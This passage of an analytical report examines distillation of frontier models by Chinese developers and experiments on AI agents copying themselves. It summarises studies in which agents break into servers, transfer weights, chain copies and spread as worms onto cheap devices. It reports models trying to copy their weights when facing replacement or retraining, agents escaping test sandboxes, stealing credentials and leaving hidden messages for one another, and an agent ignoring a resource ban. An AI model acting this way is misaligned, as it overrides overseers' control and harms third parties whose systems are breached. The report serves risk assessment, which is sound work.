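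Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders throughout reinforcement learning. He argues that it would be too expensive and that the benefit would be small because such grading is unreliable. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, a small number, look to him like an experiment or a way to start off an internal grading model. That explanation would fit Alibaba's 151 million exchanges less well, but Anthropic describes Alibaba's campaign mainly as a source of reasoning traces for fine-tuning, the use that Lambert considers important.

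Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of fully open reasoning models have struggled to get better results from stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model sometimes works better. This goes further than the controlled experiments described earlier, where students of the better teacher usually did at least as well as students of the weaker one. If he is right, some developers could get much of the same benefit from an open-weight teacher, without secretly querying Claude or GPT.

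Anthropic reported in September that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations with the companies' own models into Claude and trained on Claude's responses. These conversations supplied realistic prompts that the companies would otherwise have had to write or buy. That may explain the practice, since Lambert considers good prompts harder to obtain than good answers.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, the resulting models matched the science scores of ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. In mathematics, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability, so Epoch also considered broader comparisons. Olmo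 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to be several times smaller than the models from which OpenAI distilled them, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It expects distilled models to be weaker outside the areas that popular benchmarks cover, and developers to still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. MiniMax and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, spent more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Whatever they learned from other companies' models and methods, they still had to work out how to train their own. A model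 trying to rebuild itself would also have to spend compute on experiments unless it already had a working training recipe.

Anthropic reports a larger effect. In its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic also found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training text contained little about them. Anthropic has the models and data to run such a test properly, but its report gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the student models improved or how capable they were beforehand.

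Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, took a position between these in her April testimony (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said distillation can't steal a model wholesale but gives Chinese developers a clear boost by letting them speed up or skip parts of their own training. She thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up with American companies. The public evidence supports her view better than it supports the three agencies' claim, five months later, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development. The agencies' advisory infers this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are evidence of effort but not of what the campaigns achieved.

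### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Directly measuring the effect of the distilled data would require training the same model twice, once with that data and once without it. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because the base model and most of its training data belong to the Chinese developer, and the distilled data is scattered across American companies and cloud services, each of which saw only part of the traffic. Even with access to all of this, the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

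Smaller experiments avoid the cost, but their results may not hold at larger scale. The effect depends on the student's starting ability, as the earlier disputes about imitation showed, and on how the developer uses the outputs. CNAS notes that how much a grader helps a student may differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

Even in a perfect pair of training runs, the difference between the two would be larger than the loss to a real company cut off from Claude. The second run would leave out the distilled data and put nothing in its place, while a real company would use something else, such as another teacher, hired experts or more reinforcement learning. The company's loss would be much smaller than the difference between the runs if open-weight teachers are as good as Lambert suspects.

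The performance of the finished models is also inconclusive evidence of distillation. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark. Distillation could produce this pattern, because skills in science and programming may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

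Textual traces are better evidence that some copying took place. Lambert attributes Chinese models' tendency to identify themselves as Claude to training on Claude's text, and Epoch AI mentions analyses that group models by the words they overuse. Those results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But the traces do not show how much a model gained from copying, because it can pick up another model's phrases without much of its skill, as Gudibande and colleagues found with models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

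### The lag between open and closed models

Some people treat the gap between the best open-weight and closed models as a measure of what distillation achieves, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the older model, not just come within the margin of error. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

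The gap on the index averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025).

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, published a later comparison in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. K3 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released roughly three months before K3 was in the news. This rough comparison suggests that the lag had not grown since the spring and may have shrunk, but one pair of models is weaker evidence than a five-month average.

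Both figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them more closely to the public tests. Leading American companies also withhold some of their strongest models from release, and the index can include only models with enough public scores.

The lag also doesn't track the known campaigns very well. SCSP's chart of American and Chinese models, read by eye, shows a gap of about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9. If distillation were the main influence on the gap, we would expect the gap to have kept closing during 2025, when most of the six companies were running campaigns, according to the three agencies. Distillation could still have kept the gap from growing faster.

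Many other things affect the lag. Chinese developers invent their own methods, read American research, and hire people who have worked at American companies. Toner also lists other kinds of theft, such as a 2023 breach in which an attacker obtained technical information from OpenAI's internal messages. Chip supply and the choice of what to release matter too. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, so even a very successful distillation campaign might not show up in the open-weight figures.

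Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148.2. GPT-5 scored 150.0 five months earlier and took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute. The three agencies list GPT-5 among the models from which Moonshot distilled, so GPT-5's outputs may have reduced the compute Moonshot needed. Better training methods and several more months of published research would have helped too, and the scores do not separate these effects.

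## Tests of whether models can and do copy themselves

Copying a model's weights avoids the work of rebuilding it. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do this without human help, and several groups have seen it happen in the laboratory. Their results are weaker evidence of this ability if the researchers did much of the work beforehand.

### What the researchers supply in advance

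To copy itself, an agent has to obtain the weights, find a machine with suitable chips and enough storage, get control of that machine, transfer the weights and the harness, and start a copy that responds to requests. Researchers rarely leave all of these steps to the agent. They may put the weights in a folder it can read, or give it a second machine, and they usually tell it to copy itself. The success rate covers only the steps left to the agent, so a 70% rate can reflect very different abilities in different tests.

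Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a model would succeed if it tried) from propensity (whether it would try). A test in which researchers tell the agent to copy itself measures only capability.

### One step at a time

In *RepliBench* (2025), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing a copy on other machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks. (The Institute's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram.) In one family, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to move a set of weights to a different server despite security measures of varying strength.

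The tasks are separate, so no agent has to carry out the whole process. The Institute argues that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could.

The Institute tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when the Institute used only the hardest version of each task. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in one try out of fifteen would score about 50%. Outside a test, a failed try might alert someone or use up the agent's money.

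The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but failed every bank-style identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past the more realistic protections around weights.

Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Models occasionally said they had finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. According to Air and colleagues, the Institute reported in December 2025 that measured replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

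### Copying to a machine that is already available

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in 2025. They combined 32 models with the same general-purpose harness and told each system to replicate itself, without explaining how. The system could read its own weights and had access to a second machine with only basic software. It had to work out what software was missing, install it, transfer the files and start both the model and the harness. Each system had ten trials, and a trial succeeded only if the copy was running and responded to requests.

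Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each system had only ten trials, so they represent one success and seven successes. Size was not the only factor, since Air and colleagues cite a 70% rate for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same study. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, copied themselves.

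OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks and concluded that the models could complete few of them. Pan and colleagues suspect that their own harness explains the difference in results. It had the model write down what it had learned, what it still lacked and its next three steps before every action. The two companies had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to compare them with this one. A model's failure in one harness is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in another.

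### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Palisade Research, also required their agent to break into the second machine. The agent could reach that machine over a network but had no login, so it had to find a security flaw in a website running there and use it to gain control. It could then transfer the weights and harness and start the copy. They ran the experiment over 1,000 times with 22 versions of the prompt.

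The table shows the results for the first target. Models sometimes refused the task, and Air and colleagues leave those runs out of their headline rates. The last column shows the rates with refusals included.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refused | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
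| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

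Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but it raises some models' success rates substantially. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in a third of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only about a seventh of all its runs. The refusals offer limited protection because they were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the task.

The success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it cooperated, transferred the weights in all 35, and produced a working copy in 29. GPT-5 also logged in to the target in nearly every run but never produced a working copy. The older models could already hack the target, but they lacked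 the ability to install and run a large model on an unfamiliar machine. This is ordinary engineering work, and models presumably get better at it whenever developers train them to be better programmers.

The same breakdown helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones from Fudan, where the agent already had access to the machine. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs in which it gained control of the target (57%), and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 30 (30%).

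The 33% scores of Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are only loosely comparable, although Air and colleagues write that the Qwen model "already matches" GPT-5.4. The Qwen model copied its own file, which was smaller than the model of about 119 gigabytes that GPT-5.4 had to install. The Qwen set-up also used one agent to break in and a second, with a fresh memory, to do the copying, while GPT-5.4 did everything in a single session and in a different harness. Comparisons within each model family are more reliable.

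### Copies that make copies

A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving the state of a target after a successful run, starting the copy from that state, and directing it at a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and, leaving out refusals, in 6% at the third. The researchers could start each step from a success and retry as often as they liked. If each copy instead had only one try and the rates were independent, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps.

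They then ran a chain without intervening, on four machines rented from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and the new copy did the same to the third. The third copy was running on the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers ended the experiment. They describe one such chain, so they give no success rate, but it shows that the earlier results did not depend on the saved states.

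A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody shuts it down. To do that, a copy would need to find and attack more than three suitable machines on average at a success rate of 33%, or about 17 at 6%. The number of such machines outside laboratories therefore matters at least as much as the success rate.

### How soft the targets were

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets in the Palisade experiment were easy. They built the websites for the experiment, with one simple flaw in each and none of the defensive software that a company would normally run. Someone who broke into a website could find the login details for the whole machine, which is rare in practice. Every target also had the right chips and enough disk space, and the prompt gave its address.

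Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find its targets. Few servers reachable from the internet have chips that can run a large model, and only some of those servers have a flaw that current models can exploit. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think is probably the main bottleneck. They reply to the objection that the websites were easy to break into by saying that their contribution is the copying after the break-in, and that hacking ability is advancing separately.

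Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested that ability a month later on more realistic targets. They criticize many earlier hacking tests for putting a single, vulnerable service on each server and for giving the model hints. Each of their 300 servers ran one vulnerable program alongside either one or three secure ones, and the agent received only the server's address. The vulnerabilities were 30 publicly known flaws in real open-source software.

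The 19 models took control of between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers, and the distraction programs made little difference. LiveBench scores correlated strongly with success, at 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server. Luo and colleagues gave each model three tries per server and counted any success. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 took control of just under 70% of the servers. It had taken control of the Palisade target in every run that it did not refuse, which suggests that the Palisade target was easy to take over.

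This experiment measured only whether an agent could gain control of one server, not whether it could copy a model, and the servers had no active defenses. Together, the two studies suggest that the Palisade success rates would be lower against realistic servers, but not close to zero. They provide little evidence about a defended company network, and both predate the strongest current models.

### Copying itself or copying another model

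In the Palisade experiment, the Claude and GPT agents had the highest success rate, but they installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves. The researchers had stored Qwen on the agents' machine. The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it could set up a working copy of Qwen.

If Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on a second machine, Qwen would have to carry out the next step, and its success rate is far lower than Opus 4.6's. The chain would therefore lose Claude's ability after one step. It would also lose most of Claude's character, because in the persona experiments described earlier, a character carried over poorly to an unrelated model. But Anthropic could no longer end the process by switching off Claude, since the Qwen copy would run without it.

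There is little difference between copying an open-weight model and downloading it. In most successful runs, the agent transferred the weights from its own machine, but in some it downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open models. Air and colleagues had not suggested downloading them, and saw it most often with Opus 4.6. An agent that needs a capable model, but not a particular one, has no reason to transfer files from its own machine.

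*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tests whether a model can design a replicator, which is separate from whether it can move its own weights. The researchers asked models to write a self-replicating "genome" and checked whether its offspring could replicate in turn. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the 18 smaller models run locally succeeded. The researchers conclude that writing a self-replicator takes a capable model but not a particular one.

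### Copying without an instruction

A model that can copy itself is dangerous mainly if it is inclined to do so or if someone using it wants it to. People could deliberately release self-copying agents, much as they release computer worms. Most of the evidence on whether a model would copy itself unprompted comes from staged situations.

Air and colleagues summarize two experiments from 2024. In one, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus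 4, the report published with the model, described rare attempts of the same kind in fictional scenarios, typically when the model faced retraining for a clearly harmful purpose. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that humans intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

All these scenarios gave the model both a motive and an easy opportunity to copy itself. They show that a threat of replacement or retraining can prompt some models to try, but not how often a model would try in ordinary use. The 0.5% rate in Greenblatt and colleagues' control condition suggests that attempts would be rare without such a threat.

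The AI Security Institute was more worried in 2025. Citing similar experiments, it suggested that models might be failing to escape because they lacked the ability, not the motivation. Its own later results fit that suggestion poorly. According to Air and colleagues, the Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even as measured ability rose to 60%. Air and colleagues accept that current models may have no lasting motive to copy themselves, but they expect this to change as developers train agents on longer tasks. An agent that keeps running and controls more resources is more likely to finish a long task, so training could reward self-preservation without anyone intending it. These tests don't settle this long-standing argument in AI safety.

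Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure inclination in more ordinary work. They put 21 models, one at a time, in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a pool of machines that the agent could manage. In one task, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as the number of requests rose and fell. The instructions did not mention copying, but starting more instances of the service was the natural solution. The researchers recorded whether the agent started more instances than the task required, which they call overuse.

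Nearly every model started new instances, but the number varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 created two per trial on average and never exceeded the limit. Qwen2.5-72B created between six and seven and exceeded the limit in all ten trials. OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded it in 60% of trials. Qwen3-32B exceeded it in 80% of trials when it reasoned before acting and in 100% when it did not, a difference of only two trials.

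Zhang and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of the models. The table gives the share of trials in which each started at least one new instance.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to use cluster resources | Shutdown threat added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

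Claude Sonnet 4, the most careful model under ordinary instructions, violated the ban on using resources in every trial. This failure to follow instructions is worrying in an agent that manages real machines. None of the four models started new instances more often when threatened with shutdown, so the failure isn't evidence of a wish to survive.

The results support a milder reading than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more than half of the agents have "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". An agent that starts six instances when two would do has wasted computing power on a cluster it was allowed to use, as a cautious engineer might. For the Claude and GPT models, the new instances can't have contained the model itself, because its weights remained with the developer. The test does show that success rates are a poor guide to risk, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B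 both replicated in every trial but behaved very differently. It doesn't measure whether a model would leave its developer's control.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026. These incidents are a better guide than staged tests to how models behave outside them, but they do not appear to have involved a model copying its own weights.

The best-documented incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased one that caused most of the trouble. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

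The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the grader required more. Along the way, the agents took login credentials, some private data and evaluation material.

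OpenAI explains that the isolated computers in such a test carry out the actions that a model chooses. An agent that breaks out of one can act in places where it shouldn't, but the model itself stays on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could therefore end the incident by stopping the tests, and it later quarantined the weights of the unreleased model. The agents may have been closer to reaching the weights than this suggests, since they also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI has since announced changes that include tighter control over access to weights.

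The incident also shows that agents can preserve useful information without copying weights. One agent would leave notes on what it had found, and others working on different tasks would read them and continue from there. The notes disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, but within days the agents had created a new message board.

Less detailed accounts of other cases support the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange messages for about two months. CTech, citing Reuters, reported in July that OpenAI had found further cases of agents leaving their test environments, and that according to one source none was believed to have left OpenAI's own network. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported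 incidents at Anthropic too. Air and colleagues discuss an earlier Anthropic incident, in which Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real security flaws and escaped its test environment. They note that it involved no transfer of weights or replication.

These cases are better evidence about persistence than about self-preservation. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to get a better score, and the weights were no help with that. A model whose task required more copies of itself, or required it to run for longer, might behave differently.

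### Guarded weights and rebuilding

In every end-to-end test, the agent could access the weights. *RepliBench* includes tasks in which an agent has to get past security measures around the weights, but the models tested in 2025 failed the more realistic versions. Overall replication scores have risen since then, but they don't show how much of the rise came from those tasks.

The models that copied themselves were also small. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about an eighth of the terabyte that the example model needs, and it ran on two chips. A frontier model that obtained its own file would have to move far more data and find a machine, or several connected ones, with enough memory to run the copy.

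None of the tests had an agent rebuild a model. Air and colleagues mention that an AI system without access to its weights might recreate them, train a substitute by distillation or switch to another model. They tested only the last of these, by having Claude and GPT install Qwen. The replication tests measure how well an agent can install a finished file. Training a model takes many skills that installation doesn't, such as noticing when training is going wrong.

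## Tests of how little hardware a copy needs

Every target in the Palisade experiment had chips that could run a large model, and few machines outside data centers have such chips. A copy that could run on household electronics could spread to far more machines. Air and colleagues expect smaller open-weight models and more efficient ways of running them to lower this hardware requirement.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

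For each token it writes, a computer has to fetch from memory every weight the token uses, even those it fetched for the previous token. A machine can therefore run a model comfortably only if the weights fit in its memory. When a single copy writes a single text, memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, usually limits the speed more than arithmetic does.

*Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B on a 2013 storage server that cost less than $300 and had no graphics chip (GPU). The server wrote 5.2 tokens per second. The model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 26 gigabytes, and the server had to read about 4 gigabytes of weights per token, or about 21 gigabytes per second.

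The same server read Findley's prompts at 16 tokens per second, faster than it wrote its answers. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so the processors could do at least three times as much arithmetic per second as they did while writing. Reading is faster because a computer can process many prompt tokens together and use each weight it fetches for several of them, but it has to write its answer one token at a time.

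*I restarted a 10 year old Xeon 174 times* (Sørensen, 2026) describes running the same model at reading speed on a 2016 processor. Findley followed this example on older chips, where the software failed at first because the chips lacked instructions it relied on. A free AI model came close to solving the problem, and Findley then used Claude to get the software working. An agent spreading to unfamiliar machines would face the same kind of problem.

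Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, eases both memory limits. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks Gemma 4 26B to about 13 gigabytes and halves the data the computer has to read per token, though the rounding can make the model less accurate. *Consumer Inference Systems*, by Artificial Analysis, tests models on phones with 12 gigabytes of memory and includes only those that fit in 8 gigabytes after quantization, counting the working memory for the text. At 4 bits per weight, 8 gigabytes would hold at most 16 billion parameters, and fewer with that working memory included.

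Cheaper devices can hold only smaller models. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and it wrote about 13 tokens per second. A 4-billion-parameter version did not fit, because it needed 3.6 gigabytes and the computer had only 3 free. The small model could follow simple rules and produce correct commands for a kitchen light. But it also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist, even though Saxton had told it to refuse requests for any device not on a short list.

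A model too large for one machine can run on several. Each machine holds some of the weights, does its share of the calculation and sends intermediate results to the others. These results are small, often a few thousand numbers at a time, so an ordinary network can carry them. However, each token has to pass through the whole model before work on the next can begin, so the machines may be idle much of the time.

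### A model on fifteen TV boxes

Anthropic used both techniques in October, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the study, in which researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4 26B across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), so none could hold the model alone. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second.

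| Model | Hardware | Tokens written per second | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | One small computer with 4 GB of memory | 13 | 13 minutes |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | One 2013 server without a GPU | 5.2 | 32 minutes |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 TV boxes | 0.39 | 7.1 hours |

The boxes would thus take about seven hours on a task in which an agent writes 10,000 tokens, plus the time to read the results of the agent's actions. They cost $825, nearly three times as much as Findley's server, and ran the same model at a thirteenth of the speed. By the 2 × N rule, the 15 boxes together did about 3 billion operations per second, while Saxton's single computer did about 26 billion with a model that fit into its memory. The comparison is rough because the hardware and software differed, but it suggests that splitting the model wasted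 most of the boxes' capacity.

These boxes matter despite their low performance because people already have millions of them at home, often with weak security. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf infected over two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind.

### Setting up devices and spreading between them

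Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. An agent running on a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of the 9 hardware types. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) identifies the agent's model as Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed as Llama3.1-8B. If so, the agent installed a model other than its own, as the Claude and GPT agents did in the Palisade experiment.

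The agents improved when they could leave later copies notes on their attempts to set up the devices. Nolan reports that the success rate for device setup rose from 45% in the first generation to up to 84% in later ones. Red Code reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, brought no measurable improvement.

To test the full process, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted an AI worm on one of them. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. This one had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from Z.AI, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the process, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials.

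Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Even an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two simplifications. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm didn't have to break in. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server.

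The second simplification seems more serious because anyone could have stopped the worm by switching off that server. The copies therefore did not meet Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication. The researchers acknowledge this, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a harsher version of this criticism. He wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, because the researchers' own software launched the agents and the instructions told the agents to spread. He argued that the test "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school,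 viewed the study more favorably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated. The objection that the agents were told to spread is weaker, because it concerns whether a model would try, and a person who released a worm would give it those instructions anyway. The lack of a break-in also matters less for this kind of device, because Kimwolf infected millions of them. The smaller models failed even though they didn't have to break in, which is better evidence that the danger was not yet present in October.

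### A worm that ran on the machines it took over

An earlier study had already combined breaking into machines with using stolen hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research center) and other institutions. They released it on an isolated network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, all with common real-world vulnerabilities. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention.

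On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and put copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended.

The Toronto worm put a copy on about 88% of the hosts it had taken over. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B managed this in only 57% of such cases, but many of the Toronto copies were easier to make. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, and it installed the model on the machines it took over that had such a GPU. On weaker machines, it installed only a program that sent its questions to a machine with a GPU.

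The small devices extended the worm's reach, but it still needed capable hardware. Like the agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, the devices carried no model of their own. No company could cut them off, though, because the worm got its answers from hijacked machines and didn't depend on any single machine.

Guan and colleagues think earlier tests underestimated small models. They say these models can make good enough decisions but know fewer technical facts than large ones, and that a harness can supply much of the missing knowledge. Pan and colleagues suspected something similar about their own results. If they are right, a model's size doesn't reliably indicate whether it can spread.

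The researchers put the vulnerabilities in the network themselves, so the 62% figure doesn't apply to a real company's network. They also didn't give the worm a way to hide or tell it to cover its tracks, though an attacker would have every reason to do both.

### How fast the copies would multiply

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm carrying a small model would take days to double in number, with most of that time spent preparing each device. Red Code gives their estimates of the doubling time as 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4 26B. The Toronto worm was somewhat faster. It went from one machine to about 20 in a week, which is a little over four doublings, or one about every day and a half, even though it was running out of new hosts.

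If the number of infected devices doubled every two days, a worm would take six weeks to grow from one device to Kimwolf's two million. At six days per doubling, it would take about four months. Both figures assume that nobody interferes and that vulnerable devices are always easy to find. Worms without AI can spread much faster. According to Guan and colleagues, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

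Slow growth gives defenders time. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers point out that internet providers could notice large file transfers between devices that do not normally communicate. But if each group of devices runs its own model, there is no central server to switch off. A model can also look for another way in, whereas WannaCry and similar worms carried a fixed set of attacks that a software update could block.

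Even a very large population of copies would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports an estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf would match about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 130,000 copies of Gemma 4 26B, which would together write some 52,000 tokens per second. The network could attempt many small jobs at once, but each copy would need seven hours to write 10,000 tokens.

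### The forecast for the end of 2026

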